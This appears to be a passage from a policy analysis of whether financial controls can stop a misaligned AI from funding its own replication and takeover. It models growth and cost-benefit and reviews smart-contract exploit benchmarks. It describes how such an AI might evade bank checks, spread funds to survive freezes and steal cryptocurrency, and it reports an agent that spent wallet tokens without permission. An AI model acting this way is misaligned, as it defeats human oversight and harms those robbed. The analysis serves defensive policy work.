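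*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It treats RepliBench's results as weak evidence against the ability to replicate autonomously and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. Neither showed an AI continuing to replicate while having to acquire resources and avoid detection. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models copied themselves onto machines they had broken into. This involves no payment, so financial controls would not affect it.

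An AI may not need much intelligence to pay for copies of itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes self-funding software that uses bitcoin to rent servers for copies of itself. Its developers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for servers, so it has not yet rented servers from a real provider.

### Simulated checks and live banks

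Unlike a simulated KYC check, a real bank can compare an application with credit records, monitor the account after it opens, and learn from fraud at other banks.

A test uses one fixed check, but a real AI could apply to many firms. Human criminals already open accounts in false names. If 100 firms each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting an application, and their decisions were independent, an AI that applied to all of them would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one account. Sharing records of rejected applications makes firms' decisions less independent, so it could help more than a stricter check at a single bank.

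RepliBench does not measure how often an AI would get past a live bank's checks. The failure of all the models suggests that identity checks were a real obstacle in 2025, but the institute's forecast is a reason not to rely on them for long. A bank could get better evidence by letting a trusted team test its checks with a supervised AI, and by counting both the applications it rejects and the accounts it later finds had slipped through.

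### Stealing from smart contracts

An AI could also steal money, and smart contracts give researchers an unusually direct way to measure that ability. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. A flaw in its code may let a stranger take the money. Researchers can copy the blockchain, let a model attempt the theft on the copy, and count how many dollars it would have stolen.

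In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published an evaluation from a project of Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten AI models together managed to steal from 207 of them (51 percent), taking $550.1 million. The models' training data might have described some of the original thefts, so the team separately counted contracts that were exploited after that data ended. On those, simulated thefts by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 totaled up to $4.6 million.

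That sum would run one copy of the large model in the earlier example for nearly two years and nine months. But somebody had already robbed these contracts, so each certainly had a flaw. The team also gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476. The $218 profit would pay for little more than an hour of the large model.

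Newer models take much more in simulation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reran the test with 12 thefts reported since January. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months. But that rate depends heavily on a few rich targets. In the December evaluation, two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the value stolen from contracts the models could not have read about. A model can double its total by learning to exploit one more rich contract, even if its overall skill has not doubled.

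OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 smart contract flaws, built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2 percent of them on a local test blockchain, compared with 31.9 percent for GPT-5, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) then tried five agents on 22 real incidents, with up to six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and never settled on an attack. Three months later, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that its best set-up succeeded on 43.7 percent of exploit tasks, also taken from real incidents. The top agent took $57.4 million in simulation across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Newer models probably explain part of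 the gap, but the choice of contracts and the tools each team provided may explain as much. A funder should not base a decision on any one of these results.

These tests leave out what happens after a theft. In Xiao and colleagues' evaluation, an agent succeeded if its simulated balance had risen by the end. The agent didn't have to keep stolen money away from investigators or find a landlord who would accept it, and those are the stages where financial controls could work.

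Agents in real use have so far spent only trivial sums without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model failed to get free tokens for testing a trading app, then spent tokens from a funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Unlike Claude Mythos 5, whose search for money had failed, this model got what it needed. The case is evidence that a model may take funds when a task requires them, but it doesn't show whether a model could steal and keep a large sum.

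### Marino and Juels on new routes to harm

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new kinds of harm as well as speeding up old ones. They start from four properties of blockchains: no single institution controls the network, nobody can normally reverse a payment or delete a contract, addresses carry no names, and buyer and seller don't have to trust each other because a contract can guarantee payment. Agents add to the risk because they can work at great scale and tend to make errors or pursue the wrong goal.

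They illustrate the result with an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme that runs on a smart contract. Marino and Juels identify three routes to harm in this example:

- **Autonomy:** nobody can remove the contract, which may keep attracting victims even after someone shuts the agent down.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to connect the scheme with the agent, or to tell that an agent is behind it at all.
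- **Automaticity:** the agent can hire people or buy supplies through contracts that pay automatically, so a supplier need not trust the agent or even know that it is software.

Marino and Juels conclude that the ability to access cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, and that developers should test every agent for it before release. They argue that the combination of familiar blockchain crimes with agents' scale and unreliability is new, in response to an objection they anticipate, that only the perpetrator has changed.

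The estimate of e depends more on which controls each route weakens than on whether the harms are new. Autonomy weakens freezes and reversals, and anonymity weakens monitoring. Automaticity partly solves the AI's shortage of trusted associates, but only where a program can check that the seller has delivered. A program can check delivery of a digital file more easily than a month of reliable computing or a person's signature at a bank.

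The argument is also weaker where blockchains fall short of the ideal. Marino and Juels mention that stablecoins can be frozen and that a public ledger sometimes helps investigators trace people. Several of their proposed defenses use these gaps. For example, a platform that can freeze funds could require evidence of human approval before allowing an unusual transaction. An issuer could use this check without knowing whether the holder was an AI, although an AI might persuade a person to approve the transaction.

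### Defenders' use of AI

Banks and investigators can use AI too. In the earlier example, a bank's detector flagged 18,900 accounts, only nine of which were being used by ownerless agents. At half an hour per account, reviewing them all would take 9,450 hours, or about a year's work for five analysts. An AI reviewer that cleared 90 percent of the accounts would cut this to 945 hours, but it would be useless if it also cleared those nine. An AI could also read every suspicious activity report, whereas fewer than half get any follow-up in Denmark.

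Smart-contract tests are less encouraging, because models have so far been better at exploiting flaws than at detecting or fixing them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best model for each task exploited 72 percent of EVMbench's flaws, detected 45.6 percent and fixed 41.5 percent. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap, with best scores of 43.7 percent for exploiting, 37.5 percent for detecting and 23.4 percent for fixing.

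Defenders have an advantage because a developer can scan a contract before anyone puts money in it. Scanning cost Xiao and colleagues an average of only $1.22 per contract. Their agents found new flaws in two contracts, but the team couldn't reach the developers of either one. A volunteer moved the funds in one contract to safety, but an attacker took about $1,000 from the other four days after the agents found its flaw.

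Both gaps come from smart contracts rather than banks, so neither can be used to estimate how AI will change AML. An attacker can also use a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank has to test and approve a new system first. A sensible estimate allows that defenders' AI may raise e or may only keep it from falling.

### A model of growth

An AI that pays its own way can grow by reinvesting. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a loop in which an agent earns money, covers its costs, keeps a reserve and pays for a copy of itself once it has saved enough. In a simple model, the AI's money grows by a share r each month after running costs, and controls then remove a share s of the total. Each month its money is multiplied by

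(1 − s)(1 + r)

Growth stops when this factor equals 1, which happens when s = r/(1 + r). If r is 50 percent, $100 becomes $150 in a month, and the controls have to remove $50, or one-third of the $150, to bring it back to $100. The AI needs ln N / ln[(1 − s)(1 + r)] months to multiply its money by N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase takes, for example from $10,000 to $10 million.

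| Monthly growth, r | No controls | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 30% | Growth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5 months | 81 months | Never | Never | s = 9.1% |
| 50% | 17.0 months | 17.5 months | 23 months | 142 months | s = 33.3% |
| 100% | 10.0 months | 10.1 months | 11.8 months | 20.5 months | s = 50% |

Weak controls barely delay a fast-growing AI because it quickly earns back what it loses. An AI growing 50 percent a month replaces a 1 percent loss in less than a day, so losing 1 percent every month for 17 months delays it by only about two weeks. A 30 percent loss takes about 26 days to replace, which leaves only a few days of growth each month. A control can therefore look useless at most loss rates and become decisive near the threshold. Raising the monthly loss from 1 to 2 percent adds about two weeks of delay over the same 17 months, while raising it from 30 percent to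 one-third stops the growth altogether.

The model optimistically assumes that controls can reach all of the AI's savings every month. Europol's recovery rate of about 2 percent is a share of criminals' income, not of everything they own. If controls took a share only of each month's gain, the factor would be 1 + r(1 − s). With r at 50 percent, taking 2 percent of the gain would delay the thousandfold rise by about nine days, and taking 30 percent would delay it by six months. No share below 100 percent would stop it. Freezing savings therefore slows the AI much more than intercepting the same percentage of new income.

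The same financial control can stop an AI that barely covers its computing costs but may hardly affect one that already has plenty of money. One copy of the large model costs about $138,000 to run for 30 days. If the AI earns $150,000 in that time, losing 8 percent of its income wipes out the profit. If it earns $300,000, it would have to lose 54 percent. In Xiao and colleagues' search for new flaws, losing 6 percent of the proceeds would have wiped out the profit.

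The effect of these losses also depends on whether the AI's money is in one place. An average loss of 10 percent a month could mean that the AI has a single account and a 10 percent chance each month of losing everything, which would leave it only a 17 percent chance of surviving the 17 months. If the money were spread over a thousand accounts, the AI would lose close to 10 percent every month and almost certainly reach its target in 23 months. *Self-Sovereign Agent* similarly notes that replication lets a line of agents survive the loss of any one of them. But spreading the money protects it less if investigators can recognize all the copies by a shared pattern, because they may then be able to freeze many accounts together.

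The model no longer applies if an AI steals a large sum at once. In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application. An AI that stole even $10 million in a night would skip the 17 months of growth, and a control that removes a little each month would have no time to work.

The remaining control is a fast freeze. If defenders froze 66 percent of the $10 million, the share that banks held in the FBI's reported cases, the AI would keep $3.4 million. At 50 percent monthly growth, it would have $10 million again in less than three months. Its growth might be slower, since a large theft attracts attention and the victim has every reason to trace the money, but freezing two-thirds of the money still helps defenders less than it sounds.

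### From months of delay to e

Delaying an AI is useful only if people use the extra time. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Governments can use this gap to strengthen rules and make society more resilient. The institute was discussing safeguards on AI models, but the reasoning also applies to financial controls. With extra months, investigators might find the AI's servers, or developers might build a reliable way to recognize its copies, but they would have to do so before the AI stops needing money.

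That suggests defining e more exactly for the worst scenarios, as the proportion by which a control reduces the chance of catastrophe when money is the binding constraint and crosses a controllable point. If a control lowers that chance from 40 percent to 36 percent, e is 10 percent.

The growth model can provide a value if we add h, the chance each month that defenders find and stop the AI. Assume that catastrophe follows if the AI reaches its financial target first. A control that delays the AI by d months then gives

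e = 1 − (1 − h)^d

The table uses an invented h of 3 percent and the thousandfold rise at r = 50 percent. It also assumes that the AI becomes equally dangerous whether it stops needing money after 48 months or 20. The table doesn't count any delay beyond that point.

| Share removed each month, s | Delay to the target | e if the AI needs money for 48 months | e if it needs money for 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
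| 1% | 0.4 months | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 6 months | 17% | 9% |
| 30% | 125 months | 61% | 9% |
| One-third or more | Never reaches it | 61% | 9% |

With only 20 months available, tripling s from 10 to 30 percent adds no further delay, because the AI stops needing money three months after it would have reached the target without the controls. If it stopped needing money after 12 months, it would never have depended on reaching the target. Money would not have been the binding constraint, so this second case lowers m rather than e. Most takeoffs that last only weeks fall into the second case, unless the AI already has nearly all the money it needs when takeoff begins.

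In a slow takeoff, the defenders' pace can matter more than the control. When s is 10 percent, e is 6 percent if h is 1 percent, but 47 percent if h is 10 percent. If defenders do nothing with the extra time, h and e are both zero. A funder considering payment controls should therefore ask who will search for the AI during the months gained, and how well funded that search is.

The ranges below adjust the starting values for a roughly human-level AI outside a laboratory in a slow takeoff. Nobody has measured e for an AI, so the ranges are judgments informed by the tests and the model.

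| Use of the control | Against human criminals | Against the AI | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AML monitoring and confiscation | 1 to 5% | 0 to 5% | The AI has no fear of prison, and monitoring misses lawful income |
| Sanctions on a single exchange | 2 to 15% | 1 to 10% | Software can switch exchanges quickly |
| Fast freeze, counting all cases | 2 to 10% | 2 to 20% | Rent is due every day, and copies may share a pattern, but someone must still report the account |
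| Sustained pressure on a few firms the AI can't easily replace | 20 to 60% | 5 to 50% | The AI depends on computing, but many companies sell it |

The last range is the widest because it is unclear how many sellers of computing power would refuse an unidentified customer. If a few companies controlled nearly all the suitable machines, they could have the same effect as the three banks that handled most spam payments. If hundreds of small sellers kept accepting bitcoin from unidentified customers, the value would be near the bottom of the range.

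An AI far beyond human level would probably have many more ways around the controls, so the upper end of every range should be much lower for such an AI, perhaps a few percent.

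## Count the costs to banks, customers and users of AI

C is the full extra cost of a control, meaning everything that banks, their customers, governments and users of AI give up because the control exists. A bank's compliance budget includes its spending on software and staff, but not the harm to a customer who loses an account or to someone whose AI agent can no longer pay a bill.

It is easy to count a cost twice, for example by listing an analyst's wages under both compliance and false alarms, or to mistake a transfer for a loss. When Wells Fargo makes customers responsible for their agents' payments, it shifts the cost of a mistake from the bank to the customer but doesn't increase that cost. Who bears a cost still matters, because firms are careless with costs that fall on others.

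### What banks spend

In the cost analysis for a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) puts the total cost of US AML compliance at "several billion dollars per year" and calls the public data scarce. It estimates the cost to federally supervised banks and credit unions at $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion a year, with a median of $414,300 per institution and a mean of $598,700. FinCEN appears to have calculated the range by multiplying that median and mean by about 9,000 institutions, because the results match. If so, the upper end is the better estimate, because multiplying the median by the number of institutions leaves out much of what the largest ones spend.

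Vendors' figures are far higher. Mayer Brown (2025) cites a figure of $61 billion a year for the United States and Canada from LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much of the AML system, quotes $59 billion for US financial institutions alone, about 11 times the top of FinCEN's range for banks. Some of the gap exists because the vendor counts more kinds of firms and work. But the vendor also benefits when compliance looks expensive, so FinCEN's range is a safer starting point.

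Better cost data will take a while. In September 2025, FinCEN announced a cost survey of non-bank financial firms, but Orrick (2026) reports that the Treasury then decided to start with a pilot covering only money services businesses, such as money transmitters.

C is only the cost that one more control would add, so none of these totals measures it. Unit costs are more useful for estimating C, and the best ones come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Anti-money laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks in 2018. They spent an average of $15 on customer checks for each new account, ranging from $5 to $44. A new identity check that doubled the average would therefore cost about $15 million per million new accounts.

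Set-up costs varied even more. When banks had to start identifying the owners of company customers, one very large bank spent $3.7 million on the change, while a small credit union spent less than $100. Overall, anti-money-laundering compliance made up about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. GAO warns that 11 banks can't represent the whole industry, but other studies have found the same pattern. A rule that ignores size would therefore probably burden small banks most.

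### False alarms and refused accounts

One community bank in GAO's sample reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year. It investigated 60 of them and filed nine suspicious activity reports. The whole process cost about $37,000, or roughly $4,100 per report and $5 per alert. Banks can therefore afford many false alarms when staff dismiss most of them quickly.

Finding a rare kind of AI agent could cost much more. In the earlier example, a bank with a million accounts needed 9,450 hours to review 18,900 flagged accounts, only nine of which belonged to ownerless agents. At an assumed $60 an hour, the review would cost $567,000, or $63,000 for each ownerless agent flagged. About 9,900 of the flagged accounts belonged to people who weren't using an agent. If each of them spent an hour proving it, and we value that hour at $25, customers would lose time worth about $250,000, which the bank's budget would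 not show.

When a bank closes an account, the customer loses more than an hour. GAO estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks near the US border with Mexico (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of AML risk. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering between 2014 and 2016. A later GAO report, also titled *Bank Secrecy Act*, links banks' reluctance to serve money transmitters and nonprofits to concerns about AML and sanctions compliance. Some of the harm therefore falls on migrants who send money home and people who receive aid abroad.

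These surveys count banks rather than customers, and some of the closures must have been justified. FinCEN reports that about 5.6 million US households, or 4.2 percent, had no bank account in 2023, which is an upper bound on the number affected. Many of them lack an account for other reasons, such as having too little money to keep in one, so the true number is lower by an unknown amount.

Extra checks can give banks an incentive to refuse people. If a customer brings in $200 a year and extra checks cost $500, the bank saves $300 by closing the account, and it doesn't have to compensate the customer. A duty to monitor AI agents closely would give banks the same reason to drop small businesses that use them.

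### Privacy

According to FinCEN, 432 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access to banks' reports in fiscal year 2024, through a portal with more than 12,000 users. Anthony puts the number of reports at more than 27 million a year. The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, so they have no chance to correct a mistake.

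About 72 percent of the staff GAO surveyed at six federal agencies had used the reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This supports counting the reports' value in B, but it doesn't cancel the harm to the people whose records investigators searched, most of whom had probably done nothing wrong.

Privacy has no market price, so any dollar figure for it is somewhat arbitrary, but it can still help to ask how small a figure would change the decision. In the earlier example, better detection of fake identities had a B of $166 million a year. If 100 million account holders each valued the privacy they lost to it at $2 a year, that $200 million cost alone would exceed B.

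AI-specific controls could reveal more about customers than current controls do. A bank can already see that a customer paid a cloud company, but a register of AI agents and their mandates would also show what the customer had asked the agents to do.

### Useful services delayed or blocked

Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that when banks block outside agents, customers lose automated transfers, trades and purchases through the bank's website. Read-only access avoids part of this loss.

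The loss is probably small today. Charles Schwab turns away major agents at most a few dozen times a week, going by its chief executive's remarks in IBTimes UK. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), only 24 percent of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. But Schwab can't count the customers who would have used an agent if it had let them, and demand may grow quickly as agents improve. If 10 million people would each gain $50 a year from an agent that manages their bills, a one-year delay would cost them $500 million.

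Higher interest should be counted separately because most of it would come out of banks' profits. At the interest rates given earlier, a household with $10,000 in a checking account would earn $320 to $490 more a year if an agent moved the money. Blocking the agent mainly transfers money from customers to banks, though a regulator who cares about households may still count the lost interest as a cost. On the other hand, Business Today notes that fast automated withdrawals could destabilize banks that depend on cheap deposits.

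Milder controls preserve more of the benefit. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes the accounts that the brokerage Robinhood offers for agents. These keep the agent's money separate, limit what it can spend and include a kill switch. Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer. Bank of America tells customers who share their login details that they are responsible for the consequences, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514*. FedScoop reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for making AI developers liable for what they build. If courts or Congress agreed, developers would have more reason to prevent mistakes, and banks might have less reason to block agents.

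### A spending cap at two thresholds

Suppose a rule lets an agent spend freely up to a threshold and requires its owner to approve any larger purchase. All the inputs here are invented:

- One million agents each make 500 purchases a year.
- One-fifth of the purchases exceed $50, and one in 50 exceeds $500.
- An approval takes two minutes, which is worth $1 at $30 an hour.
- Owners miss 2 percent of the requests. A missed purchase costs $10 on average with the $50 threshold, and $40 with the $500 threshold because the purchases are larger.
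- Banks spend $15 million a year to run the system in either case.

| | Approval above $50 | Approval above $500 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests a year | 100 million | 10 million | – |
| Time spent approving | $100 million | $10 million | Agents' owners |
| Missed purchases | $20 million | $8 million | Owners |
| Running the system | $15 million | $15 million | Banks |
| Total C a year | $135 million | $33 million | |

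The lower threshold costs $102 million more than the higher one, because owners review another 90 million purchases of between $50 and $500, at about $1.13 each. A regulator who asked only the banks would miss this difference, since both versions cost the banks $15 million. If a mistaken purchase of that size loses $150, owners would have to catch one mistake in about every 130 extra reviews to break even. If only one purchase in 1,000 is a mistake, the extra reviews save at most $13.5 million.

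The low threshold may also be less effective than you would expect from its cost. Each owner would receive about two requests a week, nearly all of them harmless, and many would start approving them without reading. An owner who receives ten requests a year is more likely to read each one. Neither threshold affects an agent that has no owner.

Real reporting thresholds have similarly large effects. According to GAO, doubling the $10,000 threshold for cash reports would have reduced the number banks filed in 2018 by 65 percent, and doubling the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports would have reduced those filings by 21 percent. Some industry groups liked the idea, but law enforcement agencies feared losing information.

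### Agents that move to self-hosted wallets

Criminals often respond to a control by moving their business elsewhere, and honest users of AI may do the same. If banks refuse to serve AI agents, a developer who wants an agent to make payments can give it a self-hosted wallet. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, but the possible cost is easy to include in the formula.

In the earlier example of a roughly human-level AI outside a laboratory, c was 0.75 and m × c was 0.30. Suppose a strict block on agents leads more cloud companies to accept bitcoin directly and keep it, and another $15 of every $100 the AI spends moves to this route. Then c falls to 0.60 and m × c to 0.24. The other controls at the remaining points now cover a fifth less of the AI's spending, so the block helps only if it averts more harm than those controls no longer prevent. The loss would be smaller if the money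 moved to stablecoins instead, since issuers can freeze them.

Ordinary users would bear a cost too, since they could rarely reverse a mistaken payment. Probably only a limited amount would move today, for the reasons Denton gives. But a block gives sellers a reason to build the alternative, so the cost could grow. Supervised accounts like Robinhood's reduce this pressure by giving honest developers a legal route.

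### Attacks on a register, and political uses

An attacker who could alter a central register of AI agents might list a hostile agent as trusted, or remove honest agents and stop their payments. A power to cut agents off is riskier still, because a forged command could stop payrolls and supply orders across the country within minutes. The attacker could be a misaligned AI with good hacking skills, in which case these controls would add to its power.

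Insiders can also misuse a register. In 2020 a FinCEN adviser pleaded guilty to conspiring to give suspicious activity reports to a journalist. Good security lowers this risk, and its cost belongs in C, but a database with thousands of legitimate users is hard to protect.

Financial defenses can be misused for political ends without a break-in. The current dispute in the United States is over "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts for reasons the customer considers illegitimate. Conservative groups, cryptocurrency firms and others say that banks dropped them because of their politics or their lawful business. Banks tend to blame anti-money-laundering rules and pressure from supervisors, and confidentiality often prevents them from explaining a particular closure.

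In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had denied services on political or religious grounds or because of lawful business activities. That December, the OCC reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries such as oil and gas, firearms and cryptocurrency, or put them through extra review, between 2020 and 2023. In January 2026 Trump sued JPMorgan for $5 billion, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denied.

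The OCC's findings concern policies toward whole industries, so they don't show how many people lost accounts because of their opinions. But the dispute shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell a risk decision from a political one. It also shows that some officials can push banks to drop a customer and others can push them to take one back. With a register of agents, a government could refuse to register its critics' software, or order banks to accept the agents of a company it favored.

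In February 2022, during protests that blocked central Ottawa, the Canadian government used emergency powers to let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. It revoked the emergency after nine days, and the account holders soon regained access to their money. A federal court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable, but not until January 2024, too late to protect them. A power to cut off AI agents would need a narrow legal trigger, a short time limit and quick court review, but these safeguards would make it slower to use in a real crisis.

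### Shutting AIs out of lawful earning

Some researchers want to give AIs money or property as a reason to cooperate, and strict financial controls could make that impossible. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make the best-known case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe a prisoner's dilemma between a capable AI with its own goals and the humans who could switch it off or retrain it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

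Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then gain from a long series of small trades with people, and it would lose future trades if it attacked them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 from peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If trade adds 2 to each side's gain from peace, peace is worth 5 to each, which is more than the 4 from attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace also depends on each side believing that the other will keep it.

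Critics can reply that wealth is a source of power. An AI that earns money by trading can buy computers, hire people and pay for lobbying. If its savings raise the value of a successful attack from 4 to 6, attacking becomes worthwhile again. Trade gives a richer AI more to lose, but only while people can offer it something it can't easily get without them. The proposal therefore looks most promising for an AI at roughly human level and least promising for one far more capable.

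Both arguments are theoretical, and they apply only to controls that prevent an AI from earning money lawfully. An AI could be paid through a capped account that a human trustee supervises, which would limit what it could buy. Under current law, an ownerless AI already has no honest way to open an account, so a new ban would change little now, but it would do harm if it blocked a later reform.

A planner could include that cost in C by comparing it with e. Suppose a ban on earning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 36 percent by keeping money away from hostile AIs. If lawful earning would instead have lowered it to 38 percent by persuading some AIs to cooperate, the ban's net benefit is two percentage points, not four. Nobody has good estimates for either effect.

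### How reversible AML rules have been

Denton sees it as an advantage of financial controls that they are easy to reverse. That is true of a setting in a bank's software, but the record on reversing anti-money-laundering (AML) laws is mixed.

Many duties have lasted and grown. Since the early 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. That sum then bought about as much as $75,000 does now, but Congress and the Treasury never raised the threshold, so the duty now covers much smaller transactions in real terms. Congress widened AML duties after September 11, 2001, and in 2018 banks had to start identifying the owners of company customers. The GENIUS Act then extended AML duties to stablecoin issuers.

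The government has recently moved to ease AML regulation instead. FinCEN postponed an AML rule for investment advisers until 2028. In April 2026, it proposed not to take enforcement action against banks with properly established AML programs unless they had significant or systemic failures in carrying them out. FinCEN says the proposal is meant to reduce the compliance burden, but banks would still have to run the programs.

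A full withdrawal is rarer. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024. FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report.

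The duty was new, and it fell on millions of small business owners who could complain to their representatives. FinCEN had estimated in 2022 that it would cost companies about $22 billion in the first year and more than $5 billion a year after that. By contrast, the older duties fall on banks that have already built their compliance departments, and thousands of investigators rely on the results. A control on AI agents that only banks had to carry out would probably be hard to remove after a decade.

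Withdrawing the ownership rule also didn't undo all of its effects. Companies could not recover the time they had spent on reports. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN will delete the information it collected about US persons. Aschettino, in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, describes a one-time deletion coordinated with the National Archives. The deletion protects privacy, but it would make it much slower for a later government to restore the control. Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, doubts that this is necessarily the end of reporting for US companies. If reporting returns, they will have to file again.

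A planner can include the risk that a control will outlast its usefulness. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the $500 approval rule in the worked example stays in force for ten years after it stops being useful. At $33 million a year, that adds an expected $99 million to C, before discounting.

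## Combine the estimates and choose under uncertainty

With m and c separated, the formula for the value of a control is

V = Σ (p × m × c × e × L) + B − C

As before, p is a scenario's probability, m is the chance that money is the binding constraint, c is the share of the money that crosses a controllable point, e is the fraction of harm averted, and L is the loss from catastrophe. B is the benefit against human criminals, and C is the cost. Every term has to cover the same years.

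Because e is a proportional cut in the chance of catastrophe, L has to be the average loss across all cases, including those that end well. If a catastrophe would cost $25 trillion and would occur in 40 percent of cases, L is $10 trillion.

### The break-even probability

With only one scenario, V is zero when p × m × c × e × L equals C − B. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = (C − B) / (m × c × e × L)

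and the control is worth having if the scenario is more likely than p*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that C is $2 billion, B is $1.5 billion, L is $10,000 billion, m is 0.5, c is 0.4 and e is 5 percent. The denominator is then $100 billion and p* is 0.5 percent, so even someone who gives the scenario a 1 percent chance should want the control. If e is 0.05 percent instead, the denominator is $1 billion and p* is 50 percent. Even the more worried forecaster in the earlier example, who gave the outside scenario a 30 percent chance, should then reject the control.

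Both values of e are within the 0 to 5 percent range estimated for general AML monitoring against a roughly human-level AI. In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values.

| Input | Range | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1.25% to 0.36% |
| c | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.5% to 0.22% |
| e | 0.05% to 5% | 50% to 0.5% |
| L | $1 trillion to $100 trillion | 5% to 0.05% |
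| B | $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion | 0.8% to 0.2% |

Better estimates of m and c would change the answer by a factor of two to four, while the uncertainty about e changes it by a factor of a hundred. L matters as much as e, but less when we compare the control with other ways of preventing the same catastrophe.

If B rises from $1.5 billion to $2 billion, p* falls to zero and the control pays for itself whatever anyone believes about AI. Analysts studying a shared control should therefore check whether B covers C before debating takeoff, since fraud losses are much easier to measure. AI-specific controls rarely break even this way. With B at zero and everything else the same, p* is 2 percent at the high value of e and 200 percent at the low value, where the control can't break even in any scenario.

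We can also solve the formula for the break-even value of e, which is 0.5 percent for the control in the example when p is 5 percent. A planner who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that e is 5 percent and a 90 percent chance that it is zero has an average e of exactly 0.5 percent. The planner can therefore calculate a result despite a wide range for e, but the result mostly reflects how much weight they give to the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

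Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated, so the formula sums over scenarios. Suppose two kinds of AI are equally likely. One badly needs money and hides it well (m of 0.8, e of 1 percent), and the other rarely needs money and hides it poorly (m of 0.2, e of 9 percent). The average m is 0.5 and the average e is 5 percent, and multiplying them gives 2.5 percent. The correct figure is the average of the two products, which is 1.3 percent.

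### Other uses of the same money

At a p of 5 percent and the higher e, the control averts an expected $5 billion of AI harm for a net cost of $0.5 billion. That is a tenfold return, but almost any small effect looks excellent when multiplied by an L of $10 trillion, and advocates can always propose a larger L if the return looks too low.

Comparing the control with other safety spending removes this temptation, because the same L applies to both. The control lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.4, or one in 5,000. The last 0.4 is the chance that the scenario ends in catastrophe.

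Now suppose an AI laboratory could spend the same money on its own security, for example by isolating training systems and monitoring its own agents. If the scenario that security addresses is as likely and as dangerous as the one the financial control addresses, security averts more harm if it prevents more than 1 percent of the harm in its scenario, because the financial control prevents m × c × e, or 1 percent. Security acts on the AI directly, so neither m nor c reduces its effect. Nobody has a good measurement of what security programs achieve either, but 1 percent is a low threshold.

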